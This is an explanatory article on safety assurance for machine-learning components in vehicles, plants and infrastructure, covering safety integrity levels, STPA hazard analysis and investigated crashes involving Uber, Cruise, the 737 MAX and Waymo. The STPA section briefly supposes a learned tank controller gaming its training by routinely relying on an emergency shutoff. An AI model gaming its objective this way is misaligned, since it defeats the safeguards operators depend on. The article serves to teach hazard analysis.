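# Safety assurance for AI components in vehicles, machinery and infrastructure

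## What it means to put an AI component in a safety-critical system

A safety-critical system is a system whose failure can injure people or damage property or the environment. Car brakes, flight controls, railway signals, chemical reactors, power grids and waterworks all qualify. For a long time such systems ran on mechanical parts, relays and software that engineers wrote line by line. Many now also contain learned components, whose behaviour comes from training on data instead of from written rules, such as a network that finds pedestrians in a camera image or a model that predicts when a pump will fail. Safety assurance is the work of finding out how the whole system could hurt someone, making that less likely, and giving a regulator or buyer good grounds to accept the result.

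Learned components complicate safety assurance because its methods were developed for parts that engineers could specify in advance and then check. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), a report by a US expert committee, describes machine learning and safety engineering as two professions with different methods, standards and cultures. Machine-learning researchers mostly study how well a model performs in isolation, while safety engineers study what happens once a part is built into a system.

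### The control loop and the component's authority

Nearly all of these systems contain a control loop. A sensor measures a physical process. A controller compares the measurement with a target and works out a correction, which an actuator such as a valve, motor or brake applies. The process changes, and the cycle repeats. In a waterworks, for example, a gauge might read the water level in a storage tank, and the controller would compare it with a target of three metres and open or close an inlet valve.

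A learned component can do part of the sensor's job, for instance by turning raw camera images into a list of nearby objects. It can also take over the controller's calculation, or sit outside the control loop and analyse the data it produces. The component's position gives some indication of the danger, but its authority is a better guide. Authority is how far a component's output can change the physical process without confirmation from anything else, and it comes in roughly four grades.

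At the lowest grade, the component advises an operator, who decides what to do. CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), guidance that the US cybersecurity agency wrote with eight partner agencies for owners of critical infrastructure, describes models that search a plant's control data for early signs of equipment trouble and alert staff. Bad advice can still affect safety. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, counts operators as part of the safety-related system wherever safety depends on their actions, and typically assumes that they fail to act correctly one time in ten.

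An AI component has more authority when it sets targets for a conventional controller. A model at a waterworks might set the tank level for each hour of the day to reduce pumping costs, while the controller still moves the valve. The model can set a bad target, but a fixed limit in the controller can block any target above the tank's rim.

A neural network that converts camera images into steering commands controls an actuator directly, so a wrong output reaches the wheels unless the designers add a safeguard. CISA advises owners of industrial plants to limit such active control without a human in the loop, and warns that problems can escalate before operators notice them.

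An AI component is in the highest grade when it performs the protective function itself. An example is a vision model that monitors the area around a factory robot and cuts the power when a person steps inside. It may go months without needing to act, but a single missed detection is dangerous, and the system may be designed with no later safeguard to compensate for it.

### Hazards, safe states and the conditions of use

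A hazard is a state of the system that can lead to harm, such as a tank filled above its limit. Whether harm follows depends on circumstances, such as whether anyone is standing below the tank. Risk combines the likelihood of harm with its severity, so a rare reactor meltdown and a fairly common car crash can both be serious risks. No system has zero risk, so engineers aim for a tolerable level. The National Academies describe setting that level as a joint task for engineers, companies, regulators and the public. The level varies with context, so the same aircraft can have one tolerable risk in commercial service and another in military use.

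A safety function is meant to bring a process to a safe state, or keep it there, when a particular hazardous event threatens. The International Electrotechnical Commission, which publishes the field's basic standard, IEC 61508, gives the example of a valve that should open within two seconds when the pressure in a vessel rises to 2.6 bar (IEC, 2022). A technician can test the pressure measurement, the valve's opening and the time it takes. The IEC also specifies how reliable this function must be, as discussed below.

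A safe state is a condition the system can enter and hold without causing harm. Often this means being stopped or shut off, but some processes need continued action to stay safe. HSE gives the example of emergency cooling, where protection also depends on power and water supplies. Similarly, shutting down an aircraft in mid-flight would not make it safe.

Every safety claim also assumes certain conditions of use. The operational design domain is the set of stated conditions in which a system is designed to work. For an automated car, it might be daytime driving on dry motorways. With a learned component, engineers have to distinguish this stated domain from the conditions that the training data cover. If a manufacturer adds light rain to the design domain but the training images contain hardly any rain, the car will be used in conditions its network has hardly been trained on.

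The idea of a safety function also allows a finer sorting of AI components than the four grades. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), a technical report from two international standards bodies, assigns usage levels by the component's role in or near a safety function. The levels, in the text that the Bureau of Indian Standards (2024) adopted without change, run as follows:

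- Level A covers AI inside a safety-related system. A1 applies where the AI can make automated decisions, A2 where it cannot, as with some diagnostic tools.
- Level B covers AI that engineers use only while developing such a system.
- Level C covers AI outside the safety function that can still affect it indirectly, for example by changing how often the safety function has to act.
- Level D covers AI that designers have separated well enough that it has no effect on the safety function.

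The model guarding the robot is clearly A1. The model choosing tank levels would usually fall under C. The steering network is harder to place because the level depends on the rest of the design as well as on the component. C seems right if an independent safety function can override the network, and A1 if none can.

### How reliable a safety function has to be

Safety functions can fail too, so engineers specify how reliable each one must be. IEC 61508 defines four grades of reliability, called safety integrity levels (SILs). The measure of reliability depends on how often the function has to act. For a function in low-demand mode, such as an emergency shutdown that acts no more than once a year, it is the probability that the function fails when called on. For a function that acts more often or continuously, it is the rate of dangerous failures per hour.

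| Level | Probability of dangerous failure on demand | Dangerous failures per hour |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |
| SIL 2 | 10⁻³ to 10⁻² | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| SIL 3 | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| SIL 4 | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |

For scale, 10⁻⁵ failures per hour is about one in eleven years of continuous running, and 10⁻⁹ is about one in 114,000 years. (On one point the sources disagree. HSE, in guidance that dates from when parts of IEC 61508 were still drafts, gives 10⁻⁶ as the best on-demand figure that anyone may claim at SIL 4, whereas the table stops at 10⁻⁵.)

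Risk reduction is one divided by the probability of failure in the on-demand column. The valve on the pressure vessel has to achieve SIL 2 with a risk reduction of 150, so it may fail about once in 150 demands. In another example from the IEC, an unprotected process kills one person about every ten years. A safety function with a risk reduction of 80 reduces this to about one death every 800 years, though it doesn't make the accident less severe.

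Ordinary controllers fall outside this scheme. HSE lets a plant claim no better than 10⁻⁵ failures per hour for a control system that is not safety-related, and treats any system with a stronger claim as safety-related. A learned component in the ordinary control loop still needs safety scrutiny, even if nobody claims much for it, because its failures can make accidents more frequent. Suppose a conventional controller lets the tank approach overflow once in ten years, and a separate shutoff fails once in a thousand demands. The tank then overflows about once in 10,000 years. If a learned controller makes the same mistake once a year, the tank overflows about once in 1,000 years, even though the shutoff is as reliable as before. This calculation also assumes that the shutoff has its own level gauge. If it shares one with the controller, a single faulty gauge can defeat both.

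### Why the setting decides

The same image-recognition network could label holiday pictures in a photo application, so that the owner can search them, or detect pedestrians for a car's brake controller. If it mistakes a pedestrian for a postbox in the photo application, a search misses a picture. If it makes the same mistake in the brake controller, the car may not slow down. The difference lies only in what the network is connected to. Its weights, training data and accuracy score are the same in both cases, as is its training compute, on which some AI laws set thresholds.

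The setting also determines which mistakes are dangerous. If the network reports a person where there is none, the photo application shows an odd search result. Beside the factory robot, the same false alarm stops the machine, which costs money but hurts nobody. On a motorway, it can make a car brake hard in front of a lorry. A single accuracy figure combines missed people and false alarms, so an engineer cannot use it to work out which kind of error to expect.

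For this reason engineers assess the safety of a neural network, or any other part, only within a particular system and use. The IEC describes a safety integrity level (SIL) as "a property of a safety function", which includes the sensor, the logic and the valve or brake it controls. The required level depends on the application. The National Academies suggest SIL 1 for traffic lights at a junction and SIL 4 for an aircraft's electronic flight controls. A safety case, the structured argument that a developer presents for approval, likewise covers a system in a stated use.

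### An accuracy of 97% and a target of one in a billion

The best-known statement of the problem comes from a National Academies report. It compares the best image classifier's 97.0% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, with a common expectation that a safety-critical system have an error rate of 10⁻⁹, or one in a billion. The National Academies conclude that existing machine-learning methods alone cannot close this gap. Elsewhere the report gives the classifier's accuracy as 95%.

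The 97.0% figure comes from *EfficientNet* (Tan and Le, 2019), so it does not show what current models can do. It is a "top-5" score, which counts an answer as correct if the right label is among the model's five best guesses. With a single guess, the same model scored 84.3%. A brake controller cannot act on five guesses at once without further rules for choosing among them.

The larger difficulty is the units. The 3% is a share of images. The National Academies attach no unit to the 10⁻⁹, but in IEC 61508 that number appears only as a rate of dangerous failures per hour. Dividing one by the other gives a ratio of 30 million, which means very little without a common unit. To convert the 3% into an hourly rate of dangerous failures, an engineer would need to know how many images the system processes in an hour, what share of its errors creates a hazard, how long an error lasts, and whether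 another part of the system catches it.

Under different assumptions, the gap can be far wider or almost disappear. A camera that takes ten pictures a second produces 36,000 an hour, and at an error rate of 3%, 1,080 of them would be classified wrongly. If every error were a dangerous failure, the system would miss its target by a factor of about a trillion. But most errors are not dangerous. Confusing two breeds of dog is an error on ImageNet but makes no difference to whether a vehicle should brake, and an error in one picture may disappear in the next. If the classifier were instead a protective function that failed on 3% of demands, its failure rate would fall within the SIL 1 band. It would still not earn a SIL 1 rating, because the standard also requires evidence about how engineers designed the function, and ImageNet photographs are not a representative sample of the emergencies it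 would face.

The comparison is a poor measurement but still a useful warning, because a benchmark score of this kind cannot show that a system meets a target of 10⁻⁹ per hour, however the units are converted. The committee recommends designing the system to meet its target even though the learned component cannot, and this advice holds despite the mismatch in units. That might mean adding radar and lidar (a sensor that measures distance with laser light) for cases where camera recognition fails, or having the component report its uncertainty so that the system can act cautiously when uncertainty is high.

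### What learned components lack

Safety engineers usually start from a written specification. They can write a good one for a pressure valve, but nobody can write the equivalent for "recognise a pedestrian" in terms of pixels. The National Academies observe that a learned component has a set of training examples instead of a functional specification. The examples show what the component should do in those cases, but not in others. Losing the specification is serious because specification was already the weak point of conventional control systems. In an HSE study of 34 incidents, cited by the IEC, 44% were caused primarily by problems in the specification, more than in any other phase of the system's life.

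Deep networks also lack logic that a person can trace. When conventional software opens a valve at the wrong moment, an engineer can follow the program back to the line responsible. A deep network's behaviour is spread over millions or billions of numerical parameters, and engineers cannot read through them to find a gap or an error. Not all AI has this problem. The ISO/IEC report notes that engineers can sometimes set the parameters of a simple model by hand and then follow existing safety standards. The software libraries that run a network may also pass a conventional review even when the network itself does not. The report places deep-learning models in its two harder technology classes. For the first, extra methods can fill the gaps in existing standards, but for the second, the report identified no adequate methods at the time of publication. It adds that some safety standards forbid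 AI. More detailed guidance is in preparation. The comment period on the committee draft of ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 3*, a set of worked examples, closed in April 2026.

Engineers also lose the ability to predict how the component will behave on new inputs, though seldom because it is random. A typical image classifier gives the same answer every time it receives the same image, although large language models often have some randomness built in. The classifier's mistakes are therefore what safety engineers call systematic failures, which follow from the design and recur whenever the same conditions occur. Installing a second copy of the network does not help, since both copies make the same mistake on the same image.

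Engineers cannot predict which images a neural network will get wrong. Even a network that makes no errors on its training data may err on the next image, and the mathematical guarantees that would limit such errors rest on assumptions that, according to the National Academies, do not hold in practice. A camera image consists of so many numbers that every new image is, pixel by pixel, far from every earlier one. This makes it hard to define what the training data cover, and hard for the component to detect when an image falls outside that coverage. Changes too small for a person to notice can also cause errors. In one demonstration that the National Academies committee reproduces, researchers made such a change to a photograph of a school bus, and a well-known network classified it as an ostrich.

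## How accidents arise: four investigated cases

After a system mislabels an object in an image, it still has to predict what the object will do, choose a response and carry it out, and a person or a second mechanism may be able to intervene before anyone is injured. Investigators have traced these steps closely in a handful of cases. Three of the four below involve automated cars. The fourth involves an airliner whose faulty function contained no machine learning, so it helps show how much of the trouble comes from machine learning and how much from ordinary design.

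### Uber in Tempe, 2018

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car from Uber's Advanced Technologies Group hit and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car, a Volvo that Uber had fitted with its own automated driving system, was driving itself at about 44 mph (71 km/h), with one employee supervising from the driver's seat. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) accident report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), reconstructs the last seconds from the car's data.

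The sensors worked, and radar detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact, when the car was about 350 feet (107 metres) away. But the software kept changing its classification of her and never settled on "pedestrian".

| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Standing still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Standing still |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
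| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and unknown | Switches between the two |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Standing still |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Standing still, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

The changing labels did so much damage because the software discarded an object's recent track whenever its label changed. To predict where an object would go, the software combined that track with a goal typical of the object's type, so that a vehicle in a lane would normally be expected to continue along it. Without a track, the software repeatedly treated a woman walking steadily across the road as a new, stationary object. When a label lasted a little longer, it predicted that she would travel along the neighbouring lane. The design also made no allowance for people crossing away from a crosswalk, although Uber's operators told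 the NTSB that they routinely encountered such people.

With 1.5 seconds left before impact, the software planned to steer around her. By 1.2 seconds she was fully in the car's path and there was no longer room. This met Uber's definition of an emergency, which triggered a one-second pause before the software could brake. Uber had added the pause because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake or swerve violently. During the pause the software rechecked the hazard and the operator could take over, but no alarm sounded until the pause ended, 0.2 seconds before impact. Even then the software did not brake hard, because it was designed to brake to its limit only if that could avoid the collision altogether, and otherwise to slow the car gradually. The car was travelling at 39 mph when its operator grabbed the wheel, 0.02 seconds before impact.

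A rough calculation from the NTSB's figures suggests that removing the one-second pause alone would have changed little. Uber had capped automatic braking at 7 m/s² and the rate at which it could build up at 5 m/s³. At that rate the brakes need more than a second to reach the permitted maximum, so even without the pause the car would have hit her at a little over 30 mph. Tempe police found that the Volvo could slow at an average of 0.92 g on that road. If it had braked that hard at once, it would have stopped in about 21 of the roughly 22 metres available.

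Two safeguards could still have prevented the crash. The first was the Volvo's own automatic emergency braking, but it switched off whenever Uber's system was driving because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and the brake module had no way to rank competing commands. The second was the operator. She looked down towards the bottom of the centre console for 34% of the time the car was moving, and records show that her phone account was streaming a television programme throughout the trip. She looked down 6 seconds before the crash and up again about 1 second before it. Uber had cut the number of people in each car from two to one the previous autumn.

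The NTSB named the operator's distraction as the probable cause, and listed Uber's poor risk assessment and weak oversight of its operators among the contributing factors. It also described such distraction as a typical effect of complacency about automation. Researchers have studied this problem in work on human takeover, discussed below.

### Cruise in San Francisco, 2023

On 2 October 2023, a car driven by a human hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi in the next lane. The taxi, which belonged to the General Motors subsidiary Cruise, also hit her and stopped. It then moved forward, dragging her about 20 feet (6 metres).

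The engineering firm Exponent, which analysed the technical causes, found that the car had accurately detected and tracked both the pedestrian and the other car before the collision, according to Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024). Accounts of its braking differ. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-086* (2023), which Cruise wrote and filed with the US road-safety regulator, NHTSA, describes the braking as aggressive. Carrier Management (2024), an insurance trade publication, summarises Exponent as finding that the car slowed only marginally, a fraction of a second before it hit the pedestrian.

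The failure occurred in the next step. After any collision, a separate subsystem decided whether the car should stay where it was or pull over out of traffic, based on the location of the impact, its apparent severity and who else was involved. In this case, the subsystem mistook a frontal impact for a side impact and commanded the car to pull over. Pulling over is often sensible, since a car stopped in a live lane can cause another crash, but here a person was under the car and the only safe response was to stay still.

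Other errors made things worse. Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet* reports that the car failed to detect that it was already in the lane next to the kerb, so moving would have achieved little. The woman's feet and lower legs stayed visible in a side camera until the final stop. The software detected them briefly but did not classify or track them, and most of her body was outside the view of the lidar. Exponent found no fault in the sensors. The software had been tracking the woman a moment before it lost her, but nothing in the design kept the car still until it had accounted for her.

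Cruise recalled the software in all 950 of its driverless systems. It told the regulator that, with the updated collision subsystem, the car would have remained stationary. By then California had suspended its permit for driverless vehicles. Cruise later dismissed many of its leaders and cut 24% of its workforce, as Koopman (2024) reports in a safety analysis of the crash.

### The Boeing 737 MAX, 2018 and 2019

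Boeing's manoeuvring characteristics augmentation system (MCAS) was conventional flight-control software. According to AirlineRatings, an aviation website, it was meant to make the 737 MAX handle like earlier models when the nose pointed too high, which it did by pushing the nose down. Its purpose was modest, but it had a great deal of authority because it could change the flight path without the pilots' agreement.

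MCAS relied on a single angle-of-attack sensor, which measures the angle at which the aircraft meets the oncoming air. On a Lion Air flight from Jakarta on 29 October 2018, that sensor was misaligned and falsely indicated that the nose was too high, so MCAS repeatedly pushed it down. All 189 people on board died. A crash in Ethiopia the following March, which investigators linked to similar problems, killed another 157, and authorities grounded the aircraft model worldwide (Arkansas Democrat-Gazette, 2019).

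Indonesia's investigators produced a 322-page report with 89 findings and, as Bellamy (2019) notes, did not settle on one cause. Cranfield University's *Lion Air Flight 610* (2019) lists nine contributing factors from the report, including the reliance on one sensor. Another was Boeing's assumption, based on guidance from the US aviation regulator, that pilots would respond to a change in flight conditions within three seconds. The Lion Air crew took longer and did not understand what the aircraft was doing. HeraldNet's *Lion Air crash report points to Boeing, pilots, maintenance* reports that their flight manual and training had not covered MCAS.

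Boeing's hazard analysis also relied on the assumption about pilots. Boeing had rated an MCAS malfunction as "Major", which in aviation is two steps below catastrophic. AirlineRatings' *Lion Air MAX report finds Boeing, airline, pilots contributed to tragedy* quotes passages from the final report saying that the assumed crew response did not hold once MCAS activated repeatedly, and that the real effects were inconsistent with that rating. A written specification was not enough here. Engineers could read every line of MCAS and still underestimated what it could do to an aircraft.

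Boeing's correction was simple. World of Aviation reported that MCAS would in future compare readings from both of the aircraft's angle-of-attack sensors.

### Waymo and the school buses, 2025 and 2026

Drivers in Texas must stop for a school bus flashing its red lights, because children may be crossing. In autumn 2025, Waymo's driverless taxis often stopped, then drove on while the lights were still flashing or the stop arm was still out.

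NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo's filing for the resulting recall, traces this to a bad interaction between two features. Waymo had designed its cars to avoid holding up priority vehicles, including public buses and school buses. This feature had been in place for some time without causing the problem, until a software release on 20 August 2025 changed how the system predicted what other road users would do. With the new predictions, the system could classify a car waiting for a school bus as blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and move the car to clear the way.

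Waymo recorded the first known case on 22 September and updated the software between 5 and 17 November so that it no longer prioritizes getting out of the way over waiting for the bus. The recall covered 3,067 vehicles. Waymo knew of 12 traffic citations connected with the fault but no collisions, so the case involved exposure to a hazard rather than injury.

*Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026) reports that the Austin school district had documented 23 violations by late January 2026, and that a district spokesperson said they had continued after the update. One of them happened differently. The preliminary findings in NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describe how, on 12 January, an empty Waymo in Austin was the first vehicle to stop for a bus. It sent a remote assistant in Michigan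 the prompt "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the bus while its stop arms were still extended. Five human drivers also passed the bus.

On 9 November 2026 NHTSA announced a formal check on whether the recall had worked, covering 2,895 vehicles. According to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*, most of the incidents occurred after Waymo said the correction was in every car. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March. NHTSA has not yet established what caused the later incidents.

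Waymo issued two more recalls in 2026 that resemble the school-bus case because the car often had the relevant information and responded badly to it. In April a car detected possibly impassable flood water on a 40 mph road, slowed down and carried on. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), Waymo narrowed the operational design domain as an interim remedy, and stopped driving at times and places with a high risk of flooding on faster roads while it worked on a permanent fix. Waymo issued the other recall, described in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), after cars repeatedly drove into motorway construction zones, including seven incidents in the San Francisco Bay Area on a single day. Waymo attributes that day's incidents to cars that gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards, failed to recognise the zone, or both. The flood recall covered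 3,791 vehicles and the construction-zone recall 3,871.

### The failures side by side

The table describes the original school-bus fault, not the later incidents. Investigators did not name a missing safeguard in every case, so some are inferred from what happened.

| Case | Component's error | Design decision that let it through | Missing safeguard | Correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uber | Changing labels, never "pedestrian" | Erasing the track at each new label; withholding hard braking | Working factory brakes; an attentive operator | Keep the track; brake at once; leave Volvo's system on; two operators |
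| Cruise | Frontal impact taken for a side impact | Pulling over after some collisions | A rule to stay still after losing track of a person | New collision software |
| 737 MAX | False reading from one sensor | Great authority on the strength of that reading | A cross-check with the second sensor; pilot training on MCAS | Compare both sensors |
| Waymo | Prediction that the car was in the way | Letting "clear the way" outrank "wait for the bus" | A fixed priority for the bus's stop signals | New order of priorities, now under review |

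### Would a better model have prevented the harm?

Better recognition would probably have prevented the Uber crash. Uber reran the crash in simulation with software from September 2018, which recognised the pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original impact, began braking more than 4 seconds before it and avoided her. But the newer software also kept an object's tracking history when its label changed and allowed for people crossing mid-block, so the result cannot be credited to better recognition alone. Even the old software might have predicted her path if it had consistently labelled her a pedestrian.

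She might also have survived without any improvement to Uber's software if Uber had not switched off Volvo's emergency braking, a function already on sale in an ordinary family car. Volvo simulated this braking on 20 variations of her movements. The car avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly, and Volvo had an interest in the result, so the exact numbers may not be reliable. After the crash, Uber changed its radar frequency and worked out with Volvo which system's braking commands should take priority, which suggests that the conflict between the two systems could have been resolved earlier.

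In the Cruise case, judging the collision type correctly would have prevented the dragging, though not the first impact. The pedestrian's legs were in the camera image, and a better detector might have used that evidence. A cruder rule would have worked with the detector the car already had: if a tracked person disappears at the moment of a collision, the car does not move. That rule would leave more cars standing in traffic after minor bumps, which might cause some extra crashes. An engineer has to weigh these effects when setting the rule, however good the detector is.

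MCAS had no model to improve. A more sophisticated calculation would also have gone wrong if given the same false reading, unless it had something else to compare the reading with. A second sensor could provide that comparison, and the same applies to a neural network that depends on one camera.

Of the four cases, the Waymo recall fits least well with the idea that better models solve the problem. The hazard appeared when Waymo changed its prediction method, presumably to improve it. The new method may well have been more accurate on average. It was dangerous in combination with an older feature that had caused no such trouble before, and testing the predictor by itself could easily have missed that. In the incident of 12 January, however, better recognition would have been a real safeguard, because a car that could reliably read the bus's signals would not have needed to consult someone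 in Michigan.

These cases do not show that a larger model was necessary. The recall filings for the Cruise crash and the school buses do not state whether a learned component produced the error or how much computing power was used to train any such component. Better recognition would have helped in some places, but for each original fault engineers could also identify a change to the surrounding design that would have interrupted the sequence of events.

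### The limits of this evidence

These four cases were chosen because they are well documented, so they cannot show how often such failures happen or which kind is most common. Calculating a rate requires a count of failures and a matching count of opportunities for failure. Waymo's chief safety officer cited thousands of weekly encounters with school buses across the United States, but Austin's 23 violations come from one district whose buses carry cameras, so the two figures cannot be combined into a rate. Crash rates for whole fleets, covered below, are based on better data.

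Cars dominate the public record partly because US companies must report crashes of automated vehicles under a federal order, Standing General Order 2021-01. NHTSA's *PE23018 Close Resume* shows that two such reports prompted the regulator to investigate Cruise. Another led NHTSA to open an inquiry into a collision in Santa Monica that left a girl with minor injuries (*Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school*, 2026). Hazards that don't result in a crash can go unreported under the order. The school-bus investigation began with media reports, according to NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), and many of the violations might never have been discovered without cameras on the buses.

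Much of the evidence also comes from the companies involved. Cruise and Waymo wrote their own recall filings, and Uber and Volvo ran the simulations of the Tempe crash. This matters because a company may not tell officials everything it knows. In a report that Cruise (2024) submitted to California's utilities regulator, the law firm Quinn Emanuel found that more than 100 Cruise employees knew about the dragging before the company briefed officials the next day. Cruise's representatives did not mention the dragging aloud because they meant to show a full video and rely on it to show what happened. In three of the meetings, connection problems probably kept officials from seeing the video clearly and in full.

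Far less is documented about power grids and waterworks. RAND Europe's *AI monitoring and threat modelling in the UK’s critical national infrastructure* describes a project with the UK's AI Security Institute that focuses on energy and water and also covers food and telecommunications. Operators in these sectors already use AI to predict maintenance needs, forecast demand and support operating decisions, but RAND Europe finds only limited information on where they have installed it, how much they depend on it and whether they could recover if it failed. Evidence is scattered across sectors, and no method for monitoring the risk has been widely adopted.

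The project is developing indicators to fill that gap, covering how far an organisation is exposed to AI, what could make that exposure dangerous, and how mature its precautions are. For now, the lack of a well-known case like Tempe in a waterworks is weak evidence of safety, because nobody reliably knows which waterworks use AI or what it controls there.

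## How hazards are identified and given a risk budget

Hazard analysis is a structured search for the ways a system can reach a hazardous state. Engineers do it before the system runs, so unlike the investigators in Tempe, they have no crash data and work instead from the design and their knowledge of similar equipment. They then set the maximum acceptable frequency for each hazard and divide that allowance, called the risk budget, among the parts of the system.

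Suppose a chemical plant stores a flammable solvent in a tank, and the level must not pass 4 metres. A neural network, trained on a simulation of the tank, reads a level gauge and a flow meter and moves the inflow valve. It has more authority than the earlier waterworks model, which only set a target for a conventional controller. The hazard is overflow. The tank and its numbers are invented, but the analysis follows the steps engineers use.

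### Searching for unsafe commands

The MIT engineer Nancy Leveson developed System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which treats an accident as a loss of control over a process. A broken part or a wrong assumption in the design can cause that loss. The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) divides the analysis into four steps.

Analysts begin with the losses they want to prevent, which for the tank are injury or death, polluted ground and lost production. They then identify the system states that would lead to those losses under the worst surrounding conditions. These states are the hazards, and each must describe the whole system in terms its designers can control, such as "level above 4 metres". "Gauge failure" is not a hazard in this sense because it is only one possible cause, and an analyst who starts there may overlook the others. "Wind blowing towards the village" is not one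 either, because no engineer can change the wind. Analysts then restate each hazard as a constraint, in this case that the level must stay below 4 metres. If that constraint is broken, a further one requires the plant to detect the overflow and contain the liquid.

The next step is to draw the control structure, a diagram of who can command what and which information comes back. The operator is at the top and can change the production rate or switch the valve to manual. The network is below the operator and commands the valve. The tank is below the network, and its gauge and flow meter send readings back up. Every controller also has an internal picture of the state of the process, which Leveson and Thomas call a process model. In a conventional controller, a programmer can point to the variable that holds the tank level, but a neural network may have no such variable, or none that anyone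 can find.

Analysts then look for unsafe control actions, which are commands that would lead to a hazard in a particular context. The context is essential because designers would leave out a command that was always dangerous. A command can be unsafe in four ways.

| How the command can be unsafe | Closing the inflow valve | Opening the inflow valve |
|---|---|---|
| Not given | The network leaves the valve open as the level nears 4 metres | No overflow |
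| Given | No overflow | The network opens the valve when the tank is nearly full |
| Too early, too late or out of order | The network closes the valve too late | The network opens the valve before an operator has reopened the outlet |
| Stopped too soon or applied too long | The network lets the valve reopen before the level has fallen | The network holds the valve open after the tank reaches its target |

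Closing the valve when there is no need to reduces production but cannot overfill this tank. In a different plant, the same command might be dangerous. A slide from IPA, a Japanese government agency for information technology, gives the example of a chemical reactor where a computer closes the water valve while the catalyst valve is open.

Some entries need a number. If the tank has a floor area of 10 square metres and liquid enters at 50 litres a second, the level rises 5 millimetres a second when nothing flows out. A gauge reading that arrives 30 seconds late is therefore 15 centimetres too low, and the level rises another 5 centimetres while a valve closes steadily over 20 seconds. The entry "too late" then becomes a constraint that a tester can check: the network must command the valve shut by the time the gauge reads 3.8 metres. Leveson and Thomas tell analysts to list unsafe commands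 even where a safeguard exists, because the safeguard may not work when needed.

### Finding the causes

The last step is to ask why an unsafe command might occur, and why a safe command might not have its intended effect. Thomas (2025), in *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios*, sorts the answers into four classes by where in the control loop the trouble lies. For the tank they might include these:

- The readings are right but the command is wrong. The gauge shows 3.8 metres, and the network keeps the valve open because its training never included a blocked outlet.
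- The readings are wrong, so the command is too. The gauge works out the level from the pressure at the bottom of the tank. A supplier delivers a solvent 10% lighter than usual, and the gauge shows 3.6 metres when the liquid stands at 4.
- The command is right but the valve does not carry it out, because a technician left it in manual.
- The valve closes and the level rises anyway, because liquid is flowing back through a drain line.

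In the case of the lighter solvent, no component has failed. The gauge measures pressure accurately, the network's output is reasonable for that reading, and the valve moves as commanded. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) likewise says of AI systems in general that a control loop can produce an unsafe command and a loss even when every component works properly.

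Learned controllers cause the most trouble when they receive correct readings but give the wrong command. Thomas has analysts ask experts why the controller would make such a decision, and in one real project the experts answered in under 15 minutes. Experts may not be able to answer this for a neural network, though they can look at how it was trained. Suppose the simulated tank had an automatic shutoff, and training penalised overflows but not shutoffs. The network could learn to fill the tank until the shutoff acts, so that a device meant for emergencies is used routinely.

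Each scenario suggests a constraint. Only the first changes the network, because it requires training to include blocked outlets and count every shutoff as a failure. The plant also needs a level measurement that does not depend on the liquid's density and a signal showing the valve's actual position, and someone has to check the drain line.

### What other methods would catch

Failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA) starts from the parts. For each part, an engineer lists the ways it can fail and what would follow. For example, the gauge could stick, the valve could jam open, or the network's computer could lose power. This works well for hardware, and the failure rates engineers collect are useful for the risk budget. But FMEA assumes that parts behave the same way together as they do in isolation, and that they fail at random, so that each failure can be given a probability. Leveson and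 Thomas argue that software and people do not fail at random. An FMEA table could list "wrong output" as the network's failure mode, but it would not show when to expect it.

In slides on the site of INCOSE, a society of systems engineers, Leveson distinguishes unreliable from unsafe behaviour. A valve that jams shut is unreliable but cannot cause an overflow, whereas the gauge with the lighter solvent is reliable but unsafe.

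The best-known real case is NASA's Mars Polar Lander, lost in 1999. Its legs vibrated as they unfolded, the touchdown sensors registered the vibration, and the software shut down the descent engines about 40 metres above the surface. The vibration was within the design limits, and the software did what its specification required. According to Thomas, the software had no requirement to keep the engines running when there was no active landing indication, and the safety assessment missed this because it relied on failure-based methods. Thomas made this diagnosis in hindsight, so it shows a gap in the older methods but does not prove that an STPA team would have found the missing requirement in time.

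Leveson and Thomas write that in every comparison so far, System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) found all the scenarios that traditional methods found and many more, at much lower cost. This claim needs some caution because they teach the method and give no figures. By contrast, *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (2025), which adapts STPA to software with machine learning, calls the method labour-intensive and dependent on experts.

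Many chemical plants would also run a hazard and operability study (HAZOP), in which a team goes through the plant pipe by pipe and considers deviations such as "more flow" or "different composition". A careful team would probably catch the lighter solvent. In practice, the alternative to STPA is usually another method of hazard analysis.

### How carmakers rate hazards

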